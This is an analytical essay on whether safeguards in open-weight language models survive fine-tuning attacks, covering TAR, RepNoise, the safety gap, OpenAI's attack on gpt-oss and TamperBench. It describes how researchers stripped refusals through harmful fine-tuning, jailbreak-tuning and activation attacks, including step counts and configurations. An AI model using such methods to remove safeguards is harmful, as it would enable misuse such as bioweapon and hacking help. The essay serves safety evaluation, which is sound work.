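Suppose an auditor had set 40% as the highest acceptable score after an attack. Judged by average scores, TAR would pass in all three subjects. Judged by worst-case scores, which are the ones that matter if the attacker can choose the attack, it would fail in biosecurity and pass in the other two. Six of the 26 biosecurity attacks raised the model's score above 50%. The inventors' own figures therefore showed a serious weakness in biosecurity before any outsider repeated the tests, though they also showed a real effect in the other two subjects.

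Averages weren't the only problem. The inventors had measured utility mainly with MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, where TAR cost about ten points. Qi and colleagues tried a wider range of tasks on both public releases of the biosecurity model. (The second came out after the inventors found biology texts mixed into the data meant to preserve ordinary abilities.)

| Measure | Undefended | TAR, first release | TAR, second release |
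|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 65.7% | 55.7% | 55.0% |
| GSM8K (school maths) | 74.4% | 1.5% | 4.8% |
| BBH (hard reasoning tasks) | 56.1% | 3.4% | 24.9% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 54.7% | 4.0% | 21.1% |
| Harmful requests given the worst rating | 4.3% | 29.9% | 18.8% |

A model that gets only one in twenty school maths problems right is not much use. Many of its answers were nonsense, and the second release also gave garbled replies to harmless questions such as "What is microbiology?" The last row uses the same 330 requests as the 2023 experiment. The training that made the model worse at biosecurity also made it more willing to help with other harmful requests, probably because it overwrote some of the earlier refusal training.

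### Advice to evaluators

Qi and colleagues don't conclude that durable safeguards are impossible. They think that testing them is harder than people assume, and they end with a checklist for anyone who tries:

1. Repeat each attack with different random seeds and report the worst result.
2. Use attack software that many people have already used and tested.
3. Search widely among the attacks that the claim covers, or narrow the claim.
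4. Measure many kinds of ability and safe behaviour, to catch side effects.
5. Before saying that a model has unlearned something, change the format of the questions, then fine-tune the model on unrelated material, and see whether the knowledge returns.

They add that an evaluator should work out how a defence operates and design attacks specifically for it, because a standard set of attacks may miss its weak point.

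The third item matters most for developers' public claims. Qi and colleagues compare a good claim to the rating on a burglar-resistant safe. A TL-15 rating means that an expert with a limited set of common tools needs more than 15 minutes to get in. The rating doesn't cover an hour-long attempt or tools outside the set, but a buyer can still use it. A claim that a model is "tamper-resistant" is much less useful if it doesn't specify the tools or the time.

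Two defences, both from 2024, are a small sample, but sceptics can point to a longer record in a neighbouring field. For years researchers have published defences for image classifiers against adversarial examples, which are pictures altered slightly so that the classifier mislabels them. Other researchers have repeatedly broken those defences, including some that had appeared at leading conferences, with small changes to the attack. Nicholas Carlini, who did much of that work, also helped re-test RepNoise and TAR.

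### Letting the attack run on

A test could fix everything on that checklist and still stop too early. Zloczower and colleagues examined this problem separately. They applied six of the fifteen defences in their survey (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to each of four open-weight models with seven or eight billion parameters. They then kept fine-tuning the models on harmful examples at three levels of intensity, for a total of 72 runs. In each run they saved the model at 21 points, the first before the weights had changed. They also attacked an undefended copy of each model in the same way.

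At each checkpoint, they measured the model's harmfulness and utility. The harmfulness score was the average StrongREJECT rating of its answers to 1,000 harmful requests that were not in the training data. Utility was its accuracy on 600 ordinary multiple-choice questions. They plotted both against the amount of training and called the result a "cost curve".

The usefulness of the curve is easiest to see in symbols. Let h(t) be the harmfulness score after an amount of training t, and u(t) the utility. An attacker wants harmfulness of at least τ from a model that still has utility of at least κ. The price of the attack is

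T = the smallest t for which h(t) ≥ τ and u(t) ≥ κ

and T is infinite if no such t exists. A test with a fixed attack budget B can show only whether T is larger than B. A defence that gives way one step after the test ends gets the same result as one that never gives way. With the whole curve, and the undefended model's curve beside it, a reader can see how much the defence adds to the price.

Zloczower and colleagues take a related check from a 2019 guide, also led by Carlini, to testing image classifiers. The guide recommends doubling the attacker's number of steps and seeing whether the result changes, since few realistic attackers can run 100 steps but not 1,000.

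In all 72 runs the model was more harmful at the end than at release. The harmfulness score, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose by 0.372 on average, with rises ranging from 0.022 to 0.520. On Llama-3.1 at the highest intensity, the six defended models finished between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one at 0.528, so by then the defences had made almost no difference. Most of the defences also did little to delay the rise. In most runs harmfulness rose during the first pass through the training data, over about the same stretch of training as in the undefended model.

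The average conceals a good deal of variety, as these four runs at the highest intensity show:

| Defence and model | Harmfulness score | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccine on Llama-2 | 0.013 → 0.393 | 0.451 → 0.537 |
| CTRAP on Zephyr | 0.028 → 0.521 | 0.574 → 0.501 |
| VAA on Qwen3 | peaked at 0.363, ended at 0.241 | 0.455 → 0.255 |
| VAA on Zephyr | never above 0.069 | 0.425 → 0.378 |

The attack on Vaccine made the model both more harmful and better at ordinary questions, which is the worst outcome for a defender. CTRAP is meant to make a model useless if someone trains it on harmful data, but in this test the model kept almost nine-tenths of its utility and became as harmful as the undefended Llama-3.1. VAA on Qwen3 did damage the attacker's model, which scored close to chance on the ordinary questions.

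VAA on Zephyr is the clear exception. Its harmfulness stayed low at every checkpoint and at all three intensities. But the undefended Zephyr had a utility of 0.664 and the defended one started at 0.425, so the defense removed more than a third of the model's measured utility before any attack. Zloczower and colleagues also note that even their longest attack had a fixed budget, and that they can't say what would happen to this model after more training.

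They ran each combination of defence, model and intensity only once, with one seed, a practice criticised in the re-test of RepNoise and TAR. This does little harm to the overall conclusion, since more attempts could only have turned up worse results for the defences. It matters more for comparisons between defences, where a single lucky run could make VAA on Zephyr look stronger than it is.

Two other limits of the tests favour the defenders. First, the testers built the protected models themselves, using the inventors' code where they could get it, and adapted SAM-unlearning from removing biological knowledge to preserving refusals, so the inventors might have built better versions. Second, some of the six methods were designed for companies that offer fine-tuning as a service and can control the later training. The inventors of those methods never claimed they would withstand someone with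 a private copy of the weights.

### Thousands of examples and hundreds of steps

According to Casper and colleagues, papers on defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. As far as they know, independent tests support resistance to only several hundred fine-tuning steps. They are discussing safeguards that developers add after pretraining, not the filtering of pretraining data.

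The gap between a claim measured in training examples and a test result measured in training steps is smaller than it looks, because each step processes a batch of examples. With 32 examples in a batch, 10,000 examples take only about 313 steps, so an inventor who reports 10,000 examples and an outsider who reports 313 steps may have observed the same result. TAR's original claim of resistance to 5,000 steps was already in steps, however, so units do not explain why the re-test disagreed with it. The published version of the paper instead claims resistance to "hundreds of steps", cites the re-test, and thanks several of the people who did it.

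The inventors seem to have accepted much of the criticism. Dan Hendrycks, one of the two senior researchers on TAR, and Frank Rudzicz, one of RepNoise's inventors, both co-authored the "several hundred steps" estimate. Domenic Rosati, who led the work on RepNoise, has gone further. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety* (2026), he, Zeng and colleagues write that existing methods, including RepNoise, "fail under systematic evaluation".

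Independent testers trained defended and undefended models on biosecurity material at five settings, three times each, and counted the steps until a model answered 60% of the WMDP biology questions correctly. In four of the settings, an undefended Llama model reached 60% in 10 to 30 steps, the model defended with RepNoise in 30 to 40, and the model defended with TAR in 66 to 126. In the fifth, the undefended model needed 93 steps and both defended models were still below 60% after about 500, so testing only at that setting would have made both defenses look durable.

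Rosati and colleagues also tested a heavily filtered model from *Deep Ignorance*, which had reported resistance to 10,000 steps. In one setting the model's score passed 60% after about 126 steps, and in another it had reached only 47.6% after 510. The two tests probably measure different things, so these results are weaker evidence against pretraining data filtering than they first appear. O'Brien and colleagues' own unfiltered model scored only about half on these questions, so undoing the filter's effect would not by itself explain a score of 60%. The undefended Llama model also jumped from 48% to over 60% within a few dozen steps, which suggests that the training material was close to the test questions. Training on such material can raise a model's score without teaching it much of the subject. It would still be worth having someone outside both groups repeat the original 10,000-step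 experiment.

### What the defenders can say in reply

One reply is that a defence is useful even if it only delays the loss of safeguards. Qi and colleagues accept this up to a point. They distinguish a safety problem, in which an ordinary user removes a safeguard by accident, from a security problem, in which somebody is trying to remove it, and agree that a defence can be useful for the first while failing at the second. Rosati and colleagues make the same distinction. A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own notes won't keep training until the model stops refusing harmful requests, so a slower loss may be as good as no loss for the hospital.

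The reply is weaker against a deliberate attacker. In the four settings where every model eventually failed, TAR multiplied the number of steps to failure by between three and seven, partly because its model started from a lower score. Casper and colleagues note that even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A sevenfold increase from a very small base is therefore not much of a deterrent, unless good training data turns out to be as hard to get as O'Brien and colleagues hope.

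There is also a theoretical reason to doubt that delay can grow into security. For well-behaved problems, the fastest standard training methods that rely on gradients alone need about

√(2LD²/ε) − 1

steps, where D is the distance from the starting weights to the ones the attacker wants, ε is the error the attacker will tolerate, and L measures how sharply the loss curves. A defender who wants to slow training down can try to increase D or L. A pretrained model is already close to weights that do well on most tasks, so D is small and hard to change, and that leaves L.

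Rosati and colleagues built a defence called SpecDef that greatly raises L while leaving the model's answers almost unchanged. In their tests on language models, ordinary fine-tuning collapsed when the defence was strong enough. They then proved that an attacker who understands such a defence can restore the original training speed, and found that the effort required grows only with the logarithm of the defence's strength. Making the defence a thousand times stronger therefore adds only a fixed amount of effort for the attacker. The proof rests on technical assumptions about how the network is built, and it covers methods that work by slowing training. Rosati and colleagues conclude that lasting protection will require a different kind of method.

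Defenders also argue that an attack which ruins the model has failed. This is partly right, which is why a cost curve should include a utility line. Rosati and colleagues count a collapsed model as a success for the defence, and VAA on Qwen3 deserves some credit on the same grounds. But an attacker whose copy collapses still has the original file and has lost only the resources spent on that attempt. Collapse protects against misuse only if every attack within the attacker's budget causes it, and a few collapsed runs can't show that.

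Tamirisa and colleagues hoped to patch weaknesses as people found them, and they demonstrated one such patch. But a patch can't fix copies that people have already downloaded, so outsiders would have to find the weaknesses before release.

The last objection is that the re-tests used mostly models of seven or eight billion parameters, while the strongest open-weight models are many times larger. A defence might hold better in a larger model, as active suppression during pretraining seemed to in the small range of sizes that Glarou and Jaggi tried, or it might hold worse. There is very little direct evidence. Rosati and colleagues ran one experiment on a model with 20 billion parameters, in which a weak version of SpecDef failed and a stronger version made training collapse, much as in the smaller models. They did not try the older defences at that size. The inventors' evidence for TAR and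 PATCHER also comes from small models, so the objection applies to those results as well.

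## The case for assuming removal and measuring what the model can then do

Inventors of built-in safeguards and sceptics disagree about how many training steps a safeguard can withstand. Some researchers and developers think an audit can mostly avoid this question by assuming that somebody will remove the safeguards. They remove the safeguards themselves before release and measure what the model can then do. If it adds little to what people can already do with other models and tools, weak refusals are no reason to withhold it. If it adds a lot, the developer needs a lasting safeguard or should keep the weights private.

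It is reasonable to assume removal because one successful attacker can make the modified model available to everyone. Tse and colleagues divide potential attackers into four levels, from ordinary users who can't modify weights to organisations with resources comparable to a developer's. A professional team can remove the safety fine-tuning from a large model and publish the result, which ordinary users then only have to download. Making removal difficult therefore protects the public only if it stops everyone who would otherwise do it and share the result.

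Testing a model as released gives little idea of what it could do with its safety fine-tuning removed. Thinking Machines' *Inkling Model Card* (2026) reports StrongREJECT scores between 98.0% and 99.8% for nine open and closed models, where higher is safer. The same models score from 27% to 53% on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard academic test, so nearly identical refusal scores can accompany large differences in capability.

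### The safety gap

Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, proposed a way to measure what refusals conceal. Their "safety gap" is the difference in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards intact and the same model without them. The ideal test would put realistic, dangerous questions to both versions and have experts mark the answers. The team, from the research organisation FAR.AI, knew of no such benchmark and thought that publishing one could be a security risk in itself. They used a substitute with two parts:

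E = a × c

Here a is the model's accuracy on the harmless WMDP questions, and c is the share of openly dangerous requests that the model answers instead of refusing. To measure c, they had a language model write 1,111 requests about biological weapons, chemical weapons and cyberattacks. To measure a, they checked which of the four answer letters the model considered most probable, so that a refusal couldn't hide what it knew. With 0 for the intact model and 1 for the stripped one, the gap is

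a₁c₁ − a₀c₀

The tests covered two families of models, Llama-3 (1 to 405 billion parameters) and Qwen-2.5 (0.5 to 72 billion). In the Llama family, accuracy on the biology questions rose with model size from around 55% to around 85%, and removing the safety fine-tuning hardly changed it. The intact models typically answered fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, while the models without safety fine-tuning answered up to 95%.

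Because a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal, the gap is roughly a(c₁ − c₀), which grows with model size as a rises. Refusal training keeps c₀ close to zero in both small and large models, so the intact models look equally safe. If stripping raised compliance from 5% to 95% at both ends of the Llama family, the gap would be about 0.50 for the smallest model and 0.77 for the largest. The Qwen models followed the same pattern. Removing the safeguards by fine-tuning also made answers to harmless trivia questions 10 to 30 percentage points worse, but this loss was smaller in larger models.

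The results cover only two model families, both with ordinary refusal training, so they don't show how large the gap would be in a model with a tamper-resistant safeguard. The product is also a rough measure, since a model that only guessed would still score 0.25 if it complied with everything. Dombrowski and colleagues add that the product may overstate the danger if models are worse at dangerous questions than at the harmless substitutes.

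An unsafe model can also have a small gap. Llama-3.3-70B answered far more dangerous requests than its relatives with its safeguards intact, which narrows its gap without making it safer. A model that never refused anything would have no gap at all. A release decision should therefore depend on the stripped model's score, a₁c₁. The gap is useful for showing how far tests of the released version would mislead. Tse and colleagues want developers to estimate the gap before training begins, when they can still choose a different model size.

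### OpenAI's attack on gpt-oss

The safety gap compares a model with safeguards to the same model with them removed. To find the marginal risk, a developer also has to compare the stripped model with whatever else is available, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss-120b before releasing it in August 2025.

Wallace and colleagues distinguish between fine-tuning a model so that it no longer refuses and fine-tuning it to have more harmful skill than it had at release. They tried to do both. They assumed an attacker who had technical expertise, the means to collect specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. That budget is far larger than those in the published tests of defences.

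They attacked the model in two domains, biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI also tracks whether models can speed up AI research, but the team left that out because gpt-oss was far below the company's threshold and a little more training was unlikely to change that.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) addresses two questions. The first is whether an attacker could bring the model up to what OpenAI calls "High" capability, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. To answer it, the researchers compared the attacked model with human experts and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged to be below High. In biology they used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse. The second question is whether the release would significantly advance what open models can do in biology. For this they compared the attacked model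 with three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking.

The attack brought refusals close to 0% while preserving general ability. OpenAI's own biology tests gave a mixed picture:

| Biology test | Expert level | Attacked gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practical laboratory knowledge, multiple choice | 80% | Below | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
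| Finding errors in published procedures | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Long answers about biological threats | About 20% | Above | Below | No clear difference |
| Finding errors in unpublished procedures | 36.4% | Below | Below | Clearly above all three |

Whether a model falls short of "experts" can depend on how one calculates the expert score. The 80% in the first row of the second column is the score for the answers that most experts chose, which is a demanding standard. An individual expert at the 80th percentile got 63%, and OpenAI reports that every model it tested did better than that.

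SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, ran four further tests. On average, the attacked model did about as well as o3 and three to five percentage points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a web browser. Considering SecureBio's other work as well, including manual testing, OpenAI describes the model as less reliable than o3 and lacking its depth.

In cybersecurity, the attack achieved very little. The main test used capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program and find hidden text. On the professional-level challenges, the attacked model scored three points below o3, and its improvement over the original gpt-oss was within the margin of error. The team also tested models on five simulated computer networks where an intruder has to carry out a series of steps, and no model completed any of them without help. Wallace and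 colleagues estimate that the model would need about 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional ones. They think a well-funded attacker could afford that many when searching published code for flaws, but that it would deter someone trying to go unnoticed on a live system.

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and concluded that the attacked model did not reach High in either domain. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological capability but would not substantially advance the frontier. They write that these findings contributed to the decision to release the model. In the later conference version, they write instead that the results led them to believe the net new harm was "limited".

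The evidence for the marginal conclusion is fairly good, since readers can see which models OpenAI compared and on which tests. The absolute conclusion is harder to check because OpenAI hasn't published its thresholds for High, as METR (2025) points out in its outside review of the method. None of the tests measured whether a novice with the model got further than one without it, although that is how OpenAI defines the danger in biology. The researchers acknowledge that most of their tests are harmless stand-ins for steps that might hold an attacker back.

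### How Thinking Machines assessed Inkling

Thinking Machines released the weights of Inkling, a 975-billion-parameter model, in July 2026. The company's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* assumes that refusal is not a durable safeguard for an open-weight model, and examines whether the release would add material risk beyond that from open models people could already download.

The company first ran its own tests. Some measured what the models knew about hacking and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and whether they could apply that knowledge in realistic settings. Others covered general misuse, including by models that operate tools, and harmful prompts in text, images and audio across 17 languages. The company reported that both models performed much like other open-weight models in all these areas.

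Four outside organisations then tested Inkling before release:

- Scale AI looked for general misuse.
- Handshake AI examined conversations with vulnerable users, including about suicide and eating disorders.
- FAR.AI, where Dombrowski and colleagues work, tested for dangerous capabilities in weapons and hacking.
- Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might scheme, sabotage its work or recognise when somebody was testing it.

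Thinking Machines reports no capabilities that would meaningfully increase risk beyond what existing open-weight models allow. Where safeguard strength was the relevant question, it reports that the safeguards were not found to be meaningfully weaker than in those models.

Finally, the company fine-tuned versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and ran the weapons and hacking tests again. These versions remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that release was unlikely to add material risk.

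Outsiders have much less evidence about Inkling than about gpt-oss, because Thinking Machines published no scores for dangerous capability, with or without safeguards. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), in *Inkling*, remarked that the model card was much shorter than he expected from an American lab. General benchmarks give some indirect support. Thinking Machines reports that Inkling scored 29.7% on Humanity's Last Exam and 63.8% on a test of command-line work, while Z.ai's open-weight GLM 5.2 scored 40.1% and 82.7%. A model that trails its open rivals in general ability probably doesn't lead them in dangerous ability. But Thinking Machines doubts that the two always go together. It suggests that much dangerous knowledge in biology comes from particular documents in the training data. If so, a weaker model trained on those documents could be more dangerous than a stronger one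 that wasn't.

Scores also leave out how easily people can use a model. According to Thinking Machines' *Inkling-Small Model Card* (2026), Inkling-Small scored 40 on a combined index of ability and the larger Inkling scored 41. In compressed form, Inkling-Small needs at least 180 gigabytes of memory and can run on a single high-end processor, while Inkling needs at least 600 gigabytes. Judged by scores alone, Inkling-Small would appear to add nothing, yet far more people can afford to run it. The difference probably matters little here, since DeepSeek had already released a model of about the same size with the same score. Thinking Machines writes that it considered accessibility but doesn't explain how much weight this had. Wallace and colleagues list the ease of running and fine-tuning a model among the factors their own comparison left out.

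Handshake AI's work also points to a limit of assuming removal. A person in distress who talks to a chatbot won't remove its safeguards first. The safeguards that matter for that person are those in the model as released, or as fine-tuned by a business for its own purposes, and a comparison of dangerous capabilities would miss the harm. Assuming removal makes sense for weapons and hacking, where the main concern is the worst user, but it can't replace the rest of an audit.

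### Small additions to a rising baseline

Judging each release by its marginal risk can permit a large increase in danger over time. Let C be the dangerous capability of the best stripped open model now available, x that of a new model, and ε the largest increase that a developer would call small. The marginal test permits release if

x − C ≤ ε

Once the new model is released, it becomes part of the baseline for the next one. After n releases that each use up the allowance, C has risen by nε, although every developer passed the test. SecureBio found a difference of three to five points between the attacked gpt-oss and DeepSeek R1-0528. Ten releases that each added four points would raise the baseline by forty. Measurement error makes this harder to notice. The margins of error in some of OpenAI's tests were several points wide, so a real increase of that size can look like no increase.

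The gpt-oss study shows how quickly a baseline can change. OpenAI began by comparing its model mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, then added Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking when they came out during the study. It found that these newer models had caught up enough that gpt-oss no longer significantly advanced the state of the art in biology, although gpt-oss had not become any safer.

A cautious developer's standard can also depend on what less cautious developers have done. In July 2025, Dombrowski and colleagues found no published safety evaluations from DeepSeek for R1 or its other models. A later, well-tested model can still look acceptable by comparison with a model that nobody is known to have tested in this way.

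Defenders of the marginal test can answer that models already released remain available even if a new one is withheld. If an attacker can get equally good help elsewhere, withholding the new model deprives researchers and businesses of it and protects almost nobody. This argument is right about any single release, but it doesn't answer the objection about the whole series of releases, because each developer can make the same argument in turn.

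The remedy is to add an absolute limit, K, so that a developer releases a model only if

x − C ≤ ε and x ≤ K

Wallace and colleagues recommend considering both marginal and absolute risk, because small increases between releases can add up. OpenAI's High threshold sets a limit on absolute risk. Under such a limit, developers can release open models that are each slightly riskier than the last until they reach it, but they can't use the small size of each increase to justify going past it. Auditors could also keep an older model in every comparison so that the results show the accumulated change.

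Somebody still has to choose K, and the right value may change. Tse and colleagues argue that it depends on how much harm a society can absorb, which depends on factors such as its computer security and whether DNA synthesis companies screen orders. Better defences could justify a higher limit, but if defences fail to keep up, a limit that was sensible one year would be too generous the next.

### Attacks that come later

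A developer that attacks its own model learns only what one team could achieve by one date. The published weights stay the same while other people's methods, data and tools improve, so the result is a lower bound on what the model will eventually be able to do.

OpenAI's attack used the company's best training methods and a large budget, making it much stronger than most outsiders could have managed. Even so, Wallace and colleagues list several ways it may have fallen short. Their specialist training data was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill. The software around the model was simple, and other researchers had got better results from more elaborate setups. An attacker might also gain something by restoring the biology documents that OpenAI had filtered out. METR notes that its review did not cover attackers with more resources than OpenAI assumed.

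The cybersecurity result looks the most vulnerable to later progress. Most of the failures that Wallace and colleagues saw came from general weaknesses rather than a lack of hacking skill. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too early on promising approaches. Better software around the model might correct some of these weaknesses without changing the weights. However, the team tried several other ways to improve the model's performance, and none added more than four percentage points.

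The marginal conclusion is easier to defend than the absolute one. If a new attack works on open models generally, it will make the older models more dangerous too, and the difference between them and gpt-oss may hardly change. OpenAI's comparison was also biased against its own model. The researchers fine-tuned gpt-oss for harm and gave it a web browser, but did not fine-tune the three open rivals or give them the same tools, so they probably underestimated the rivals. The absolute conclusion is more vulnerable because an attack that makes every open model more dangerous could bring all of them over the limit.

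Developers can allow for this by leaving a margin. Tse and colleagues argue that an open-weight model should count as having crossed a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one, because more people can modify it and nobody can supervise them. They don't say how much lower. Outsiders can also repeat the attack on the published weights as methods improve. This would at least help defenders prepare and give the next developer a more accurate baseline.

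### Models ahead of every open one

The marginal-risk argument worked for gpt-oss and Inkling because comparable open models already existed. A developer can't use this argument if its model, with the safety fine-tuning removed, is clearly better than every other open model, because attackers would have nothing similar to download instead.

Attackers could use a closed model instead of an open one. Wallace and colleagues used o3 without refusals as an upper estimate of what an attacker could get from a closed model, either by tricking it into complying or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. But the company keeps control of a closed model, so an open model that is only as capable still gives attackers something new, the same ability without supervision.

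Hacking is one example of the potential harm. Thinking Machines cites Anthropic's April 2026 report that its closed model Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities across every major operating system and browser. Anthropic first gave access to a small group of trusted organisations so they could prepare defences. If a developer immediately published the weights of such a model, attackers would get it at the same time as the people trying to repair the flaws.

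Thinking Machines proposes releasing models in stages. A developer might first give a few users access through an API, then open it to the public with monitoring, and publish the weights only if the evidence supports it. During these stages, the developer can let vetted researchers fine-tune the model on its servers and study what it does without safeguards, while keeping the ability to cut off access. Staged release also gives defenders time to repair their systems, and a model the developer holds back now may become safe enough to publish later. Tse and colleagues propose deciding how much to test a model by comparing it with the closed frontier. Models beyond the frontier would get the most intensive testing and a third-party audit, models level with it would get standard tests, and those well below it a lighter check.

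Staged release helps only if someone is prepared to halt it. Thinking Machines has not yet decided what evidence should justify moving to the next stage or stopping, and says it plans to publish more detailed criteria. Another company could also preempt that decision by releasing a stronger open model, which would raise the baseline whether or not defenders were ready.

If a model exceeds the absolute limit once its safeguards are stripped, a developer who assumes removal has to keep the weights private until defences improve or a safeguard can resist removal. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace. They think safe releases will then probably need new methods, and they name TAR and similar defences among the candidates.

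## How hard to attack and how to score the result

Before testing a safeguard, an auditor decides how much effort to allow the attacker and what counts as removing the safeguard. Whether the audit can show that the safeguard will last depends on both choices. Safeguard developers and outside testers have usually chosen differently.

### The same attacks for every model

In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) decided in advance how hard to attack and how to score the result, then applied those choices to 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Five were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with an added defence, and for these the team used the weights that the defences' developers had published.

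The team tampered with each model in nine ways. Two attacks used only harmless training data, to imitate accidental damage. Six were forms of malicious fine-tuning. The last altered the model's internal activity while it was running, without changing the weights.

For each pairing of a model with a fine-tuning attack, a search program tried 40 combinations of training settings, using earlier results to choose later ones. With 21 models and 8 attacks, that made 6,720 training runs. The attack on internal activity needed seven or eight times as much compute per run, so the team used a single combination of settings for it.

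After each run, they measured harmfulness by StrongREJECT score, from 0 to 1, and utility by accuracy on 560 questions from MMLU-Pro, a general test with ten answer options per question. They discarded every configuration that lowered the model's MMLU-Pro score by more than 10% of its original value, then kept the one with the highest StrongREJECT score. A model that started at 45% on MMLU-Pro, for example, had to score at least 40.5% after the attack.

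Write h(a, c) for the harmfulness after attack a with configuration c, u(a, c) for the utility, and u₀ for the utility before the attack. The score for one attack is

H(a) = max h(a, c), taken over the configurations c with u(a, c) ≥ 0.9 u₀

and the model's worst case is the largest H(a) among the nine attacks. This is the maximum that defines durability, with the added condition that the attacker must end up with a working model.

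Hossain and colleagues also report the average of H(a) over the malicious attacks, which gives a rough idea of how much an attacker would have to search for an effective attack. If the average is nearly as high as the worst case, almost any attack will work.

The procedure could underestimate or overestimate how harmful the model can become. The search program maximised harmfulness alone, and the team applied the utility limit afterwards. Some of the 40 tries therefore went to configurations that broke the model, and a search that applied the limit from the start might have found more harmful configurations within it. On the other hand, the highest of many noisy scores tends to be an overestimate.

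Checking a model against the utility limit is noisy as well. For a model that answers about 45% of 560 questions correctly, the standard error is about two percentage points, almost half of the 4.5-point drop that the attack is allowed to cause. Using the same questions before and after the attack reduces the noise, but a configuration close to the limit could still pass or fail by chance.

### Every model failed

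All 21 models had a worst case above 0.74. Among undefended models with seven or eight billion parameters, the worst cases ranged from 0.86 to 0.90 and the averages from 0.82 to 0.85, so an attacker would hardly need to search for the worst case.

Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage. Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after the two attacks that used such data. The search kept the most damaging harmless-data configuration, so this figure reflects a bad case of accidental damage rather than a typical one.

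The team also ran a smaller set of attacks, with 30 configurations each, on two larger models:

| Model family and attack | 8 billion parameters | Larger version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.81 | 0.86 (32 billion) |
| Qwen3, jailbreak-tuning | 0.89 | 0.88 (32 billion) |
| Llama-3, harmful fine-tuning with LoRA | 0.83 | 0.93 (70 billion) |

Jailbreak-tuning is fine-tuning that makes a model comply with a particular jailbreak, a prompt worded to get around refusals. Safety fine-tuning was no harder to remove from the larger models. This partly answers the objection that independent tests have covered only small models, but only for ordinary refusal training, because the team didn't try any of the special defences at these sizes.

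Some of the smallest models looked more resistant than they were. After malicious attacks, Qwen3-0.6B-Base had an average harmfulness score of 0.76, compared with 0.84 for Qwen3-8B-Base, but the two refused about equally often (12% and 10% of the time). The small model scored lower because its answers were vaguer and less convincing.

Special defences made little difference. One of them, CRL, trains a model to cluster its internal activity on harmful prompts so that it can't produce detailed answers to them. CRL lowered the average after harmless fine-tuning from 0.35 to 0.26. After malicious attacks, the average was 0.85 with or without CRL, and the worst case was 0.87 with it, compared with 0.88 without a defence.

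An earlier abstract of *TamperBench* described the same number of models and attacks but named "Triplet", evidently the same defence as CRL, as often the most robust and the best at preserving capability. The later version dropped that finding and concluded that current defences largely fail. I don't know what changed between the two versions, but the difference shows how easily a ranking of defences can change. Two of CRL's inventors also co-wrote *TamperBench*, so the audit of CRL wasn't fully independent, although its final conclusion went against them.

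The team also built seven defences themselves, usually with the original papers' settings, and applied each to three models. None withstood the full set of attacks while preserving utility. For four of the seven, the average score after malicious attacks stayed within 0.04 of the undefended score on two of the models. TAR lowered the average from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two.

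### Attacks the defences were designed for

Because some of these methods were designed to resist weaker attackers, Hossain and colleagues also limited one of the attacks to 64 training steps and made only 2% of its data harmful. They then tuned the settings of two defences, Booster and a simplified version of TAR, to resist this attack as well as possible. To keep the comparison fair, they searched again for the best attack on each tuned model.

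This helped in some cases. With tuned settings, Booster lowered the harmfulness score after the weakened attack from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. The simplified TAR lowered it from 0.39 to 0.22 on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. After the full-strength attack, every version of both defences still scored 0.82 or higher.

The result for Booster on Qwen3-8B is a success against a realistic threat. If a company lets customers fine-tune its model, one of them might hide a few harmful examples in a large harmless dataset. A business that hasn't checked its own data carefully might also train on such a mix by accident. The weakened attack is a fair test for claims about accidents, but it's much too easy to support a claim that an open-weight model resists deliberate misuse, because a person with a private copy of the weights has no reason to hide anything or to stop after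 64 steps.

An auditor who isn't sure which claim a developer is making can run both attacks and publish both numbers. The auditor should also report how much the defense itself reduces the model's utility. Even with tuned settings, Booster lowered the MMLU-Pro score of Llama-3-8B-Instruct by 0.08 from about 0.45, a loss of about 18%. That is nearly twice the loss the audit allows an attacker to cause.

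### A worked example: TAR

The utility problem is much larger for the inventors' published version of TAR. Judged by harmfulness alone, it looked like a modest success, lowering the worst-case score by 0.12.

| | Undefended Llama-3-8B-Instruct | TAR version |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case harmfulness | 0.88 | 0.76 |
| MMLU-Pro before any attack | about 0.45 | about 0.18 |
| Lowest MMLU-Pro allowed after the attack | about 0.41 | about 0.16 |

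Guessing would score 0.10 on MMLU-Pro, so the defended model was already close to useless before anyone attacked it.

Some of the loss comes from how the test marks answers. In 22% of its answers, the TAR model wrote out the text of an option instead of giving the letter the prompt asked for, and the grading program, which looks for a letter, couldn't credit it. When Hossain and colleagues had a language model grade the answers by their content, the score rose from 18% to 24%. By that measure, format accounts for six of the 27 points lost, though the paper's main text gives the figure as eight. Wrong answers account for the rest.

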